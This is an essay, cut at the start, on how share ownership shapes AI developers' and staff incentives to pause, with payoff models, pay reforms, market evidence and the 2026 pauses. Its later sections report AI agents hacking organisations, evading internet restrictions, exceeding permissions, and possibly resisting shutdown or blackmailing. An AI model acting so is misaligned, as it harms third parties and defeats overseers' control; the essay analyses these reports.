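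Google and Amazon are both suppliers and shareholders of Anthropic. Each holds stock worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and each is also owed more than $100 billion. A gamble that benefited shareholders at suppliers' expense would partly take money from Google as a supplier and return it to Google as a shareholder, much as a mutual's gamble would with the depositors who own it. Google and Amazon might therefore agree to postpone payments if Anthropic got into trouble, although both also build rival models and might prefer to see it shrink.

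For now, Anthropic's shareholders have little reason to gamble at creditors' expense, because the market values their shares at about $2 trillion even after accounting for everything the company has promised to pay. That could change if the share price collapsed and investors stopped buying new shares just as the larger payments began. Shareholders in a company with a few months of cash left would gain from releasing a promising model before its safety tests were finished, because the company might run out of money before the tests ended. Anthropic's founders would not have to agree to this, and the evidence from oil companies suggests that distressed firms often become more careful with money. But a company that cut its most speculative research to please its lenders might cut its safety research too.

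### What OpenAI has disclosed

A similar calculation for OpenAI is not yet possible. It has filed for a share sale only confidentially, as the Los Angeles Times noted, so it has not published a schedule of what it owes and when. Its best-known commitment is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, according to CNA. That total is a poor guide to OpenAI's own obligations unless we also know how the partners will divide the costs and how much OpenAI must pay for capacity it doesn't use.

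OpenAI may not be able to afford as long a pause as Anthropic can. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic's was running at $65 billion. Mint reported that OpenAI's losses had deepened while Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter. But OpenAI could be in a stronger position than those figures suggest if its partners carry most of the fixed costs or if it can cancel more of its agreements. A public prospectus should show how much OpenAI has to pay in the first two years regardless of use, and how much cash it has to cover those payments.

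## Shareholders who would die too, and how staff are paid

The best objection to the claim that shareholders have little reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill them, whereas a company's bankruptcy would not. An employee who counted only her money would treat bankruptcy and extinction as equally bad, but very few people think about their own deaths that way. Most would presumably give up a lot of wealth for a better chance of reaching old age and seeing their children grow up.

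### Adding the value of a life

Let L be what survival is worth to the employee apart from her shares, expressed in dollars. If L is the same whether or not the company pauses, she should want a pause when

(1 − p1)(V1 + L) ≥ (1 − p0)(V0 + L).

Suppose L is $30 million, based on the American agencies' figure of $10 million per life for her, her partner and their child. The extinction probability is again 20% if the company continues, and a pause again lowers her stake from $10 million to $7 million. Continuing is worth 80% of $40 million, or $32 million. Pausing is worth $37 million times the probability of survival, so it is better for her if it lowers the extinction probability below about 13.5%. If she counted only money, even a pause that removed all the risk would leave her worse off.

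Including L multiplies the break-even loss by 1 + L/V0, which is four in this case. If the risk is cut from 20% to 15%, she now breaks even when her shares lose about 24% of their value, instead of 6%.

If the pause doesn't change the odds, L cancels out because it appears on both sides with the same probability, and the pause still costs her $2.4 million on average. If one company's pause cuts the risk only from 20% to 19%, it justifies a loss of up to about $490,000, and L would have to be about $233 million to justify losing $3 million.

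L may well be that high. If L were $30 million, someone with $7 million would accept up to a 7.5% chance that she and her family die immediately in exchange for another $3 million, and most people would surely refuse. If the most she would accept is a 1% chance, L is $290 million, and she would want the pause even if it only cut the risk from 20% to 19.2%.

Most people would refuse because extra money matters less the more they have. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and life with $10,000 of wealth is worth nothing. The employee would then want the pause if it cut the risk to 15.6%. A founder who would have $10 billion without the pause and $7 billion with it would want it even if the risk fell only to 17.9%, because the extra $3 billion would hardly change his life. On this assumption, the richest shareholders have the most reason to be careful,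 whereas the size of a holding makes no difference if owners count only money.

Concern for strangers could matter even more, because there are so many of them. If the employee would give up one cent for each stranger's life, 8 billion strangers add $80 million to L. Few people's sympathy grows in proportion to the number of victims, but even a little sympathy can outweigh a large shareholding.

Owners of rival companies would also respond to each other differently if they put a value on their own lives. In the two-company example, owners who counted only money did better by continuing, no matter what the rival did. With an L of $30 million, the payoffs are as follows.

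| | The rival continues | The rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The company continues | $32.0m | $34.0m |
| The company pauses | $30.0m | $35.2m |

An owner still does better to continue if the rival continues, but she now does better to pause if the rival pauses. Neither company's owners would want to break an agreement to pause, and an owner would pause without one if she were at least 64% sure that the rival was pausing too. This is more hopeful than Tan's model, in which the rival deploys anyway. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival had stopped might be enough to make a joint pause last.

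### The personal case for going ahead

So far L has been the same with and without a pause. But a person who is going to die anyway might want advanced AI soon, in case it leads to cures for her diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by reversing ageing.

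In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that everyone dies. This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

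A pause is a delay, though, and the 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's second model covers delay. Each year of waiting exposes people to the ordinary risk of death, which is 1 in 40, but it also gives researchers time to make the system safer. By the formula in his appendix, people should wait until the extinction probability has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where m0 is the yearly risk of death before the launch, m1 is the risk after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining danger, the answer is about 19%. Starting from 20%, the average person should wait about eight months.

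The best time to launch depends a lot on age. At the same rate of progress, someone with 55 years left should wait more than three years, until the risk is about 14%, while someone with nine years left should accept a risk of up to 51%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. AI executives and their staff mostly belong to the second group, so his argument gives them less reason to hurry.

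His model is also more favorable to a short pause than its reputation suggests. Starting from a 20% risk, a one-year delay raises the average person's life expectancy if it cuts the risk to 18%. For a shareholder who counts only money, a coordinated one-year pause has to cut the risk to 12% to be worthwhile. So even a person with no shares who would accept an 18% chance of dying to get superintelligence should be more willing to pause for a year than an investor who considers only the share price.

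Bostrom's argument makes a pause less attractive to an employee who owns shares and would also die in an extinction. If a year's delay reduces L by 2.5%, from $30 million to $29.25 million, the pause that costs her $3 million must lower the risk to 11.7%, instead of 13.5%, to be worthwhile for her.

Later versions of the model add reasons to wait longer. If people care 3% less about each successive year, they should wait until the risk falls to about 15%. They should also wait longer if an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. However, he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work towards less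 scrupulous developers or never ending.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only people alive today, which is surprising from a philosopher whose earlier work put so much weight on future generations. He also doubts that it reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would reject the question of what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't name even 1%. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

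The first objection seems the most serious. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so his model treats a 20% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a fifth of humanity. But if a fifth of humanity died, the survivors could have children and carry on, so anyone who cares at all about what happens after they die should think the chance of extinction is worse.

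Bostrom accepts most of these limits. In an opening note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that deciding which timing is best overall would require including other factors. But a wealthy shareholder who wants to continue can find a personal justification in the paper as well as a financial one, and Haggstrom fears that Amodei will do so.

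### What staff have said and done

Some staff say they value survival far more than their shares. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would "burn my equity [shares and rights to shares] to the ground in a heartbeat" if doing so made survival 1% more likely, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. That week, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%.

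If the extinction probability is 10% and Thomas would, as he says, give up all his shares to lower it to 9%, L must be at least 90 times the value of the shares. For an average Anthropic holding of nearly $44 million, that means L is at least about $4 billion. His own life, valued at $10 million, accounts for very little of this, so he is presumably counting everybody else's too. His statement is credible as an account of his values, but he gives up nothing by making it, because nobody can offer him the trade.

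Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that staff had to stay for six months before any shares vested. Most researchers who had resigned over safety elsewhere had done so after years of work, presumably with vested shares. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

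He accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. This motive for racing is the saviour premium in Tan's model.

But Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why, and he answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," NDTV reported. He has not disclosed how much he holds. He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything.

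The formula can account for both men's positions, though they sound very different. Thomas described a trade in which giving up shares improves the odds. Coxon thinks giving up his shares would not change the odds, in which case L cancels and only the money remains. Reich answered that a speaker without a stake would have more moral authority, and Coxon agreed but kept his shares.

These cases show that some people will give up money over this risk, but not how many. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and those who post about extinction are unlikely to be typical. Coxon had already worked at OpenAI, so he could afford to lose his Anthropic shares more easily than a new graduate could. We also can't learn much from a resignation about how people behave if they stay, when they usually have to decide whether to object to one release date or one ambiguous test result. Coxon isn't sure he was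 right to leave. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.

He also suggested that staff have some collective power. In his view, the companies talk about slowing down mainly to keep employees from leaving en masse. If so, it matters a great deal what thousands of quieter employees believe about the risk, and owning shares could affect those beliefs.

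### How shares could change the estimate of the risk

So far we have assumed that the employee knows p0 and p1 and weighs her money against her life. In practice nobody knows these numbers, and people tend to find arguments more convincing when the conclusion suits them, a tendency psychologists call *motivated reasoning*.

Suppose the evidence supports an extinction probability of 20%, which a pause would cut to 13%. With an L of $30 million, the employee should narrowly favour the pause. But if she has talked herself into halving both numbers, to 10% and 6.5%, continuing looks better to her by about $1.4 million. She can reach this conclusion by trusting some reassuring test results a little too much, without ever deciding that money matters more than her family. Her estimates of how much a pause would help, or of how reckless the company's rivals are, could be biased in the same way. Coxon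 told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify continuing.

Thomas doubts that shares cause much of this bias. He wrote in an online discussion that he is biased in many ways, including by his friends, his secure and prestigious job and his wish not to upset people, but that his equity accounts for only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the total. He may be right that social pressure matters more. A researcher whose friends and colleagues all work at AI companies would probably find it hard to conclude that those companies should stop, even if she were paid entirely in cash. But people are poor judges of what influences them, and Thomas acknowledged that readers need not believe him.

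Other motives can have the same effect. Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. Motivated reasoning can also lead people to exaggerate a danger. The Hindustan Times reported that some sceptics thought OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay their share sales, whatever they said about safety.

Researchers could test how much owning shares affects staff's estimates of risk by surveying staff anonymously shortly before and after those staff sell a large part of their holdings. If the estimates rose after the sales and nothing else had changed, this would be good evidence that ownership had been lowering them.

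### Changing how staff are paid

A company can change what its employees own more easily than it can change their friends or ambitions. The table shows how a pause affects an employee with $10 million, depending on the form in which they hold it. In the table, the pause lowers the value of shares by 30%, and money counts only if people survive to spend it.

| What the employee has | Pause leaves the risk at 20% | Pause cuts the risk to 15% |
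|---|---|---|
| Shares | −$2.40m | −$2.05m |
| Half shares, half cash | −$1.20m | −$0.78m |
| Cash | $0 | +$0.50m |
| A fixed payment, due later if people survive | $0 | +$0.50m |
| Shares, with half pledged to charity and matched three to one | −$1.20m for her, −$4.80m for charities | −$1.03m for her, −$4.10m for charities |

The simplest reform is to pay cash instead of stock to the people who judge whether a model is safe to train or release. They would then have no shares that could lose value if they recommended stopping. This needn't be expensive, because they are a small part of the workforce. If a company has 100 such evaluators and gives each of them $600,000 a year in stock, replacing it with cash would cost $60 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

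A company that paid its evaluators only in cash would have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Executives make the final decision and own far more stock than the people who run the tests. Evaluators might also move to better-rewarded jobs building models if the share price kept rising, and those who stayed would still depend on the company for their salaries. None of the leading developers appears to pay its evaluators only in cash. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for the trustees who can elect most of its directors, who have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised outside evaluators early access to their systems, and a company could reasonably bar those evaluators from owning its shares.

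The main argument against paying staff in cash is that a warning is more convincing from someone who would lose money if the company heeded it. An evaluator with $10 million in shares can tell her colleagues that she will lose money alongside them if the company stops. They may trust her more than someone they see as an outsider with nothing at stake.

Suppose one model in five is dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash object to 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Evaluators paid in shares are more reluctant to object, and do so for 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A model is then 75% likely to be dangerous if an evaluator paid in shares objects to it, compared with 43% if the evaluator is paid in cash. But evaluators paid in shares miss four in ten dangerous models, while those paid in cash miss one in ten. If the danger is extinction, a miss is far worse than a false alarm,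 so cash seems the better choice, provided that executives act on the warnings.

The argument is even less persuasive outside the company, because the public can't easily tell whether financial interest leads people to play down the danger or exaggerate it. Many people suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon expected this suspicion and insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, which was easier to believe because he no longer had an interest in Anthropic's share price.

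*Company buy-backs* would reduce what staff could lose on shares they already hold. An employee who sells half of her shares halves her loss from a pause. A company could also remove the loss by promising to buy shares from staff at the old price if it paused. Anthropic has bought shares from staff, but to let them turn some of their wealth into cash, with no link to a pause. It couldn't afford to promise all its staff the old price, because at the offer price their options and stock units were worth nearly as much as all the money it had after its share sale. Covering 100 evaluators with average holdings would cost about $4.4 billion. Since the listing, staff can also sell to the public, although many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

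The rest of the staff matter too, because they could leave during a pause and take their skills to a competitor. Unvested shares normally discourage this. An engineer with $4 million in unvested shares would turn down a rival's offer of $3.5 million, but she might accept if a pause cut the value of her shares to $2.8 million. A cash bonus of $1.2 million, paid at the end of the pause, would restore her reason to stay. A company could also decide in advance which safety projects its model builders would join, or offer them paid leave. Without such plans, executives might avoid a pause for fear of losing their best people.

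Another proposal is to give staff shares that pay only if advanced AI turns out to be safe. Ordinary shares already pay nothing if everyone dies, so the condition makes a difference only in disasters that people survive, when ordinary shares might still be worth something. A fixed amount instead of shares would improve an employee's incentives. If she is due $10 million in 2040 regardless of the share price, a pause costs her nothing and any reduction in risk is a gain. The company would have to set the money aside now, so that a pause couldn't leave it unable to pay, and somebody independent would have to judge what counts as safe. Staff would also have to wait a long time. No AI company is known to have tried this.

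A prize for evaluators whose warnings prove correct would have a similar problem. Evaluators can't collect it if the company ignores a correct warning of extinction and everyone dies. If the company heeds the warning, nobody may ever learn whether it was right.

Donation pledges are the one change Anthropic has adopted on a large scale, though it adopted them as philanthropy, not as a safety measure. Thomas wrote that relatively early employees could have up to half their equity matched three to one, and later employees up to a quarter matched one to one. He has made a legally binding pledge to donate half his equity and expects to donate most of the rest. The seven co-founders have promised to donate 80% of theirs, which KSL valued at $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders could withdraw this pledge and that the size of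 Anthropic's giving depends on its share price.

A pledge reduces what the holder personally loses from a pause. If the share price fell by 30%, the founders would lose about $8.4 billion on the shares they intend to keep, instead of $42 billion, but their charities would lose the other $33.6 billion. Matching increases the charities' loss. An employee who pledges half of a $10 million stake, with a three-to-one match in shares, directs $20 million to charity. If she values a dollar for charity as much as a dollar of her own, a 30% fall costs her the equivalent of $7.5 million, compared with $3 million if she had pledged nothing.

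Someone that generous should also care a lot about the people who would die, so her L should be very large, and she ought to favour any pause that noticeably reduced the risk. But the pledge can make motivated reasoning easier. An employee who would be embarrassed to oppose a pause so that she could buy a bigger house may feel comfortable opposing one so that she can give more to malaria patients. A charity could avoid this problem by selling the shares as soon as it received them and keeping the money in something unrelated to AI, so that a later pause would cost it very little. Until staff can transfer their shares, however, the charity's money also depends on the company's growth.

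## What share prices and developers' decisions show

In early December 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic had warned investors of "existential risks", its outstanding shares had a market value of $1.63 trillion. The price could be about this high even if investors thought AI might well kill everyone, so it isn't good evidence that they disbelieved the warning.

### Why extinction barely affects a share price

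An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can usually *sell it short*, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, at a lower price if she is right. Suppose she sells an AI share short at $100 because she expects extinction. If people survive and the share rises to $120, she loses $20. If everyone dies, as she expected, she can't spend the $100. She usually can't spend it beforehand because her broker holds it as security. People who expect extinction therefore have little reason to bet on it, and share prices mainly reflect what traders expect to happen if people survive.

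Owners could also push the price down by selling their shares, but a risk of extinction gives most of them little reason to sell. Most sellers put the money into something else, and a bond or a bank deposit is just as worthless after extinction. Suppose that in a year's time, if people survive, a share will be worth $110 and a bond $105, so the share is worth 4.8% more. If there is a 20% chance that everyone dies first, their expected values are $88 and $84, and the share is still worth 4.8% more.

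A shareholder who fears extinction would do better to sell and spend the money now. If enough people did so, the price of everything that pays off later would fall, including both shares and bonds, and it would be very hard to detect the effect in one company's share price.

Inferring an extinction probability from a share price also requires knowing what the share would be worth if people survive, and analysts disagree widely about that. The Tech Portal reported that Morningstar put the fair value of an Anthropic share at $92, while MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* reported a target of $300 from Arete Research. At the closing price of $106.45 on 30 November, someone who took $300 as the survival value could infer a 65% chance of extinction, while someone who took $92 would find the shares too expensive even if extinction were impossible.

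### Interest rates, bond yields and the Cuban missile crisis

Because fear of extinction should affect all saving, economists have looked for it in interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made the case in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. ("EMH" stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) A simple version of the standard formula for the *real interest rate*, the rate after inflation, is

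r = ρ + h + γg.

Here ρ is how impatient people are, h is the chance each year that everyone dies, g is how fast consumption grows, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. People save less if they think they may not live to spend the money or if they expect to be rich anyway, and in either case borrowers have to offer more interest.

For example, suppose that impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and γ is 1. The interest rate is then 3%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 4%, while growth of 30% a year without that risk would raise it to 31%.

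Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that, across countries, long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. Because rates were low at the start of 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy or kill everyone within 30 years.

Interest rates would show an expectation of explosive growth much more clearly than an expectation of extinction. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, spread evenly over 20 years, comes to between 0.5% and 1.4% a year, and a risk of that size would raise interest rates by only about 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. Government borrowing and central banks' decisions can easily change rates by more than that.

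It is also hard to profit from interest rates that are too low. Someone who expects extinction could take out a 30-year loan and spend the money now, which makes borrowing better for her than selling a share short. However, few people can borrow enough to move the market, and the investors who can borrow that much can already buy almost anything they want. If they don't bother to borrow, interest rates can stay too low even though some of them fear extinction.

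In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how the yields on American bonds (the yearly return from holding a bond until it is repaid) changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average, mostly on long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks.

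In Andrews and Farboodi's model, this means investors either lowered their forecasts of growth or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. Perhaps some AI models were less impressive than investors had hoped. But there were few releases to study, and plenty of other news can affect bond yields over several weeks. The method also can't distinguish relief about extinction from disappointment about growth, because both lower yields.

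*Armageddon and the Stock Market*, by Richard Burdekin and Pierre Siklos, examines American, Canadian and Mexican share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by only about 1.2% over the thirteen days of the crisis, although President Kennedy is said to have put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

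A nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left many survivors, so investors who expected one had a good reason to sell. If they had thought war had a one-in-three chance and would halve share prices, prices should have fallen by about 17%. If war would have halved prices, a 1.2% fall implies a 2.4% chance of war. Investors may have trusted the two governments to reach an agreement, or not known how bad things were. Either way, share prices moved little during a danger that the president took very seriously and that traders could have bet on.

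### How AI shares moved when companies slowed down

Share prices might show how much investors think a pause would cost, even if they reveal little about extinction. Amodei called for an industry slowdown on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its training later that month. Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly, so they had no daily price, but Yeni Şafak reported that the company's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October.

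Other changes besides a slowdown could also explain that. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth dropped from 145% to 45%. OpenAI had cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. More than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, went through open models in August, up from 13% in April. The timing also fits poorly with a slowdown as the cause, since The Tech Portal noted that people were still discussing a $2 trillion valuation in early October, after the September announcements.

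Shares in companies that make chips or build data centres had also weakened before Anthropic's listing. Moran reported worries about heavy spending and weak demand, and quoted an investment manager, Gavin Ezekowitz, who thought the market was shifting from companies that build computing capacity to ones that earn money from it. A slowdown would have hurt the same chip makers, so we can't tell from a fall in their shares which worry mattered.

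A better test came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, when Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

The shares opened at $96.62, up from $91.88 at the previous close, but this does not show that investors like delays. The shares had already been rising for two sessions as technology stocks recovered. MarketBeat rated the delay as neutral news and gave more credit to revenue growth and to the company's expected inclusion in MSCI's stock indexes, which would lead funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares.

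If the delay pushed every future profit back by six weeks and no customers left, it would lower the share price by about 1.1% at a 10% discount rate, or roughly $1 a share. The shares rose by $14.57 that day, so other influences on the price could easily have hidden even a loss several times larger than $1.

Anthropic's share price has been extremely volatile. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that the shares reached $115.10 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and fell to $73.85 on 25 November. On 3 December they hit a record $122.18, 65% above that low. The valuation of $1.63 trillion is based on the record price and counts only outstanding shares. With staff options and similar awards, it would be about $2.2 trillion.

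### What set off the pauses of 2026

Developers' decisions may be more informative than share prices. If owners' financial interests drive those decisions, a company should pause when an incident threatens the value its shares would have if humanity survives, and seldom because of extinction risk alone. It should resume once further delay would cost more than another incident.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it deals with dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that cared only about money would make this change, because a pause costs most when rivals are close behind. But someone who cared only about human survival might make it too,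 since a pause that lets a less careful rival take the lead could achieve nothing or do harm.

Anthropic continued to argue for a coordinated pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and published the case for being able to pause three days later. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Buntz 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). According to an account from Fudan University, the company proposed that the leading laboratories coordinate and argued that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less.

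A company gives up very little by proposing a pause that depends on its rivals agreeing, so we can't tell from the proposal alone whether it is sincere.

Most of the actual pauses came after incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for success, until 28 August.

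Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Staff reviewing 141,000 test runs had discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

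| Decision in 2026 | What had happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Its agents hacked Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside hacking tests (August) | Claude hacked three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | Its agents evaded internet restrictions and probed government sites | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
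| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model exceeded its permissions in internal tests | No new date |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | No specific incident | At least six weeks |

This record fits the financial prediction, but we would expect nearly the same record if developers were concerned about extinction. When an AI system breaks into another company's computers, the break-in exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, and is also evidence that the developer can't control its systems. Someone who had put the probability of extinction at 10% might reasonably raise it to 15% after the Hugging Face incident, and want to stop for that reason.

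The short pauses would have been worthwhile on commercial grounds alone. At the same discount rate, delaying every future profit by two weeks costs a company worth $1 trillion about $3.7 billion, or 0.37% of its value. Owners would gain overall if the delay lowered the chance of a ruinous scandal by about 0.4 percentage points, which seems achievable given the Hugging Face attack.

Publicity may also matter. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A secret incident can't do much damage to a share price, but it is just as good a warning about the model. If developers paused as readily after secret incidents as after public ones, that would be fairly good evidence that they were worried about more than their reputations. Outsiders would need access to the companies' internal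 records to check this.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a test, because no attack by that model had been reported. The company had planned to release it in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, and KTVU reported that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns.

But businesses won't pay much for an agent that ignores its permissions, and another hack a few months before OpenAI's planned listing would have been very expensive. OpenAI might also have lost staff if executives had released a model that its own researchers thought unsafe. Staff had already expressed their views in a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's September essay had a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company that listens to worried staff may be acting on their concern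 about extinction, its own interest in keeping them, or both.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest of these decisions to explain by money alone. The company moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that the delay was not a response to any specific incident, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company planned to use the time to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. More than 100 technical staff moved to this work from teams that make models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). That is about 2% of its employees.

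A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay shows that it will, at least for a short time. The delay also came soon after the listing, when executives might have been especially keen to please new shareholders. On the day of the listing, according to the Hindustan Times, Amodei had argued that the money from the share sale would make it easier to be careful.

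There is still a commercial case for the delay. If someone stole the model, competitors could use it without paying for the years of work behind it, so better security protects shareholders as well as the public. Better alignment makes a model more useful to customers. The delay also didn't affect the models Anthropic was already selling, and it may have made Amodei's proposals for regulation more persuasive. In the same essay, he asked for laws that would block companies, including Anthropic's rivals, from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety had kept up.

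The delay would repay shareholders through lower extinction risk alone only if it cut a 20% probability of extinction by nearly 0.9 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks at one company. If Amodei doesn't expect a reduction that large either, he is probably giving some weight to other people's lives, or he expects the delay to pay for itself in some other way.

Amodei does not favour a longer stop. He wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The company has not had to act on that promise, so we don't know what evidence would persuade it to stop.

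January will be a better test. If the security and alignment work isn't finished and Anthropic waits while its rivals continue to train, each further month will cost its shareholders more. A delay that lasted most of 2027, with no incident to explain it, would be hard to attribute to commercial interest. If Anthropic starts training on time with the work half done, that would suggest it put the schedule ahead of the safety standard.

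### What Anthropic told investors about extinction

In September, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock warning to investors that the company could not guarantee its products would not cause civilization to collapse. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October was fairly similar.

Anthropic warned about existential risks and said that it worked to reduce them, but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company also warned that it might not achieve its stated purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity.

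Other passages describe how things could go wrong. Models might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to avoid losing access to a system, as CBS News reported. If Anthropic uses its models to build new ones, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to test and safeguard properly. Slowing down is the obvious remedy for that, but the company worries about falling behind its competitors.

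Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will carry out only one of Amodei's September proposals on its own, which is to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and check its safety practices. He also complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and that it plays down both the danger and how much the company would pay to avoid it.

We shouldn't read too much into the warning's presence or brevity. Companies list risks partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't told, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. A lawyer would include extinction if it were even remotely possible, but would have little reason to dwell on it, because no shareholder would survive to sue.

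The warning doesn't seem to have put buyers off. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold more shares at a higher price, according to The Tech Portal. Some buyers may have dismissed the danger, while others may have believed the warning and bought anyway.

### Who at Anthropic can order a pause

Because ordinary shareholders have so little say at Anthropic, their incentives affect its decisions only indirectly, through the share price and the company's need to raise money. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough and whether its plans can go ahead. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that they must get approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the case for going ahead rests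 heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already create.

Requiring approval here is sensible because the claim that rivals would do it anyway is the easiest justification for almost any release, and the trustees have no financial stake in accepting it. But the rule applies only once somebody decides that a report relies heavily on the claim. Sharma asks who ensures that managers get the approvals they need, and how the company would settle a disagreement among the managers, the board and the trust.

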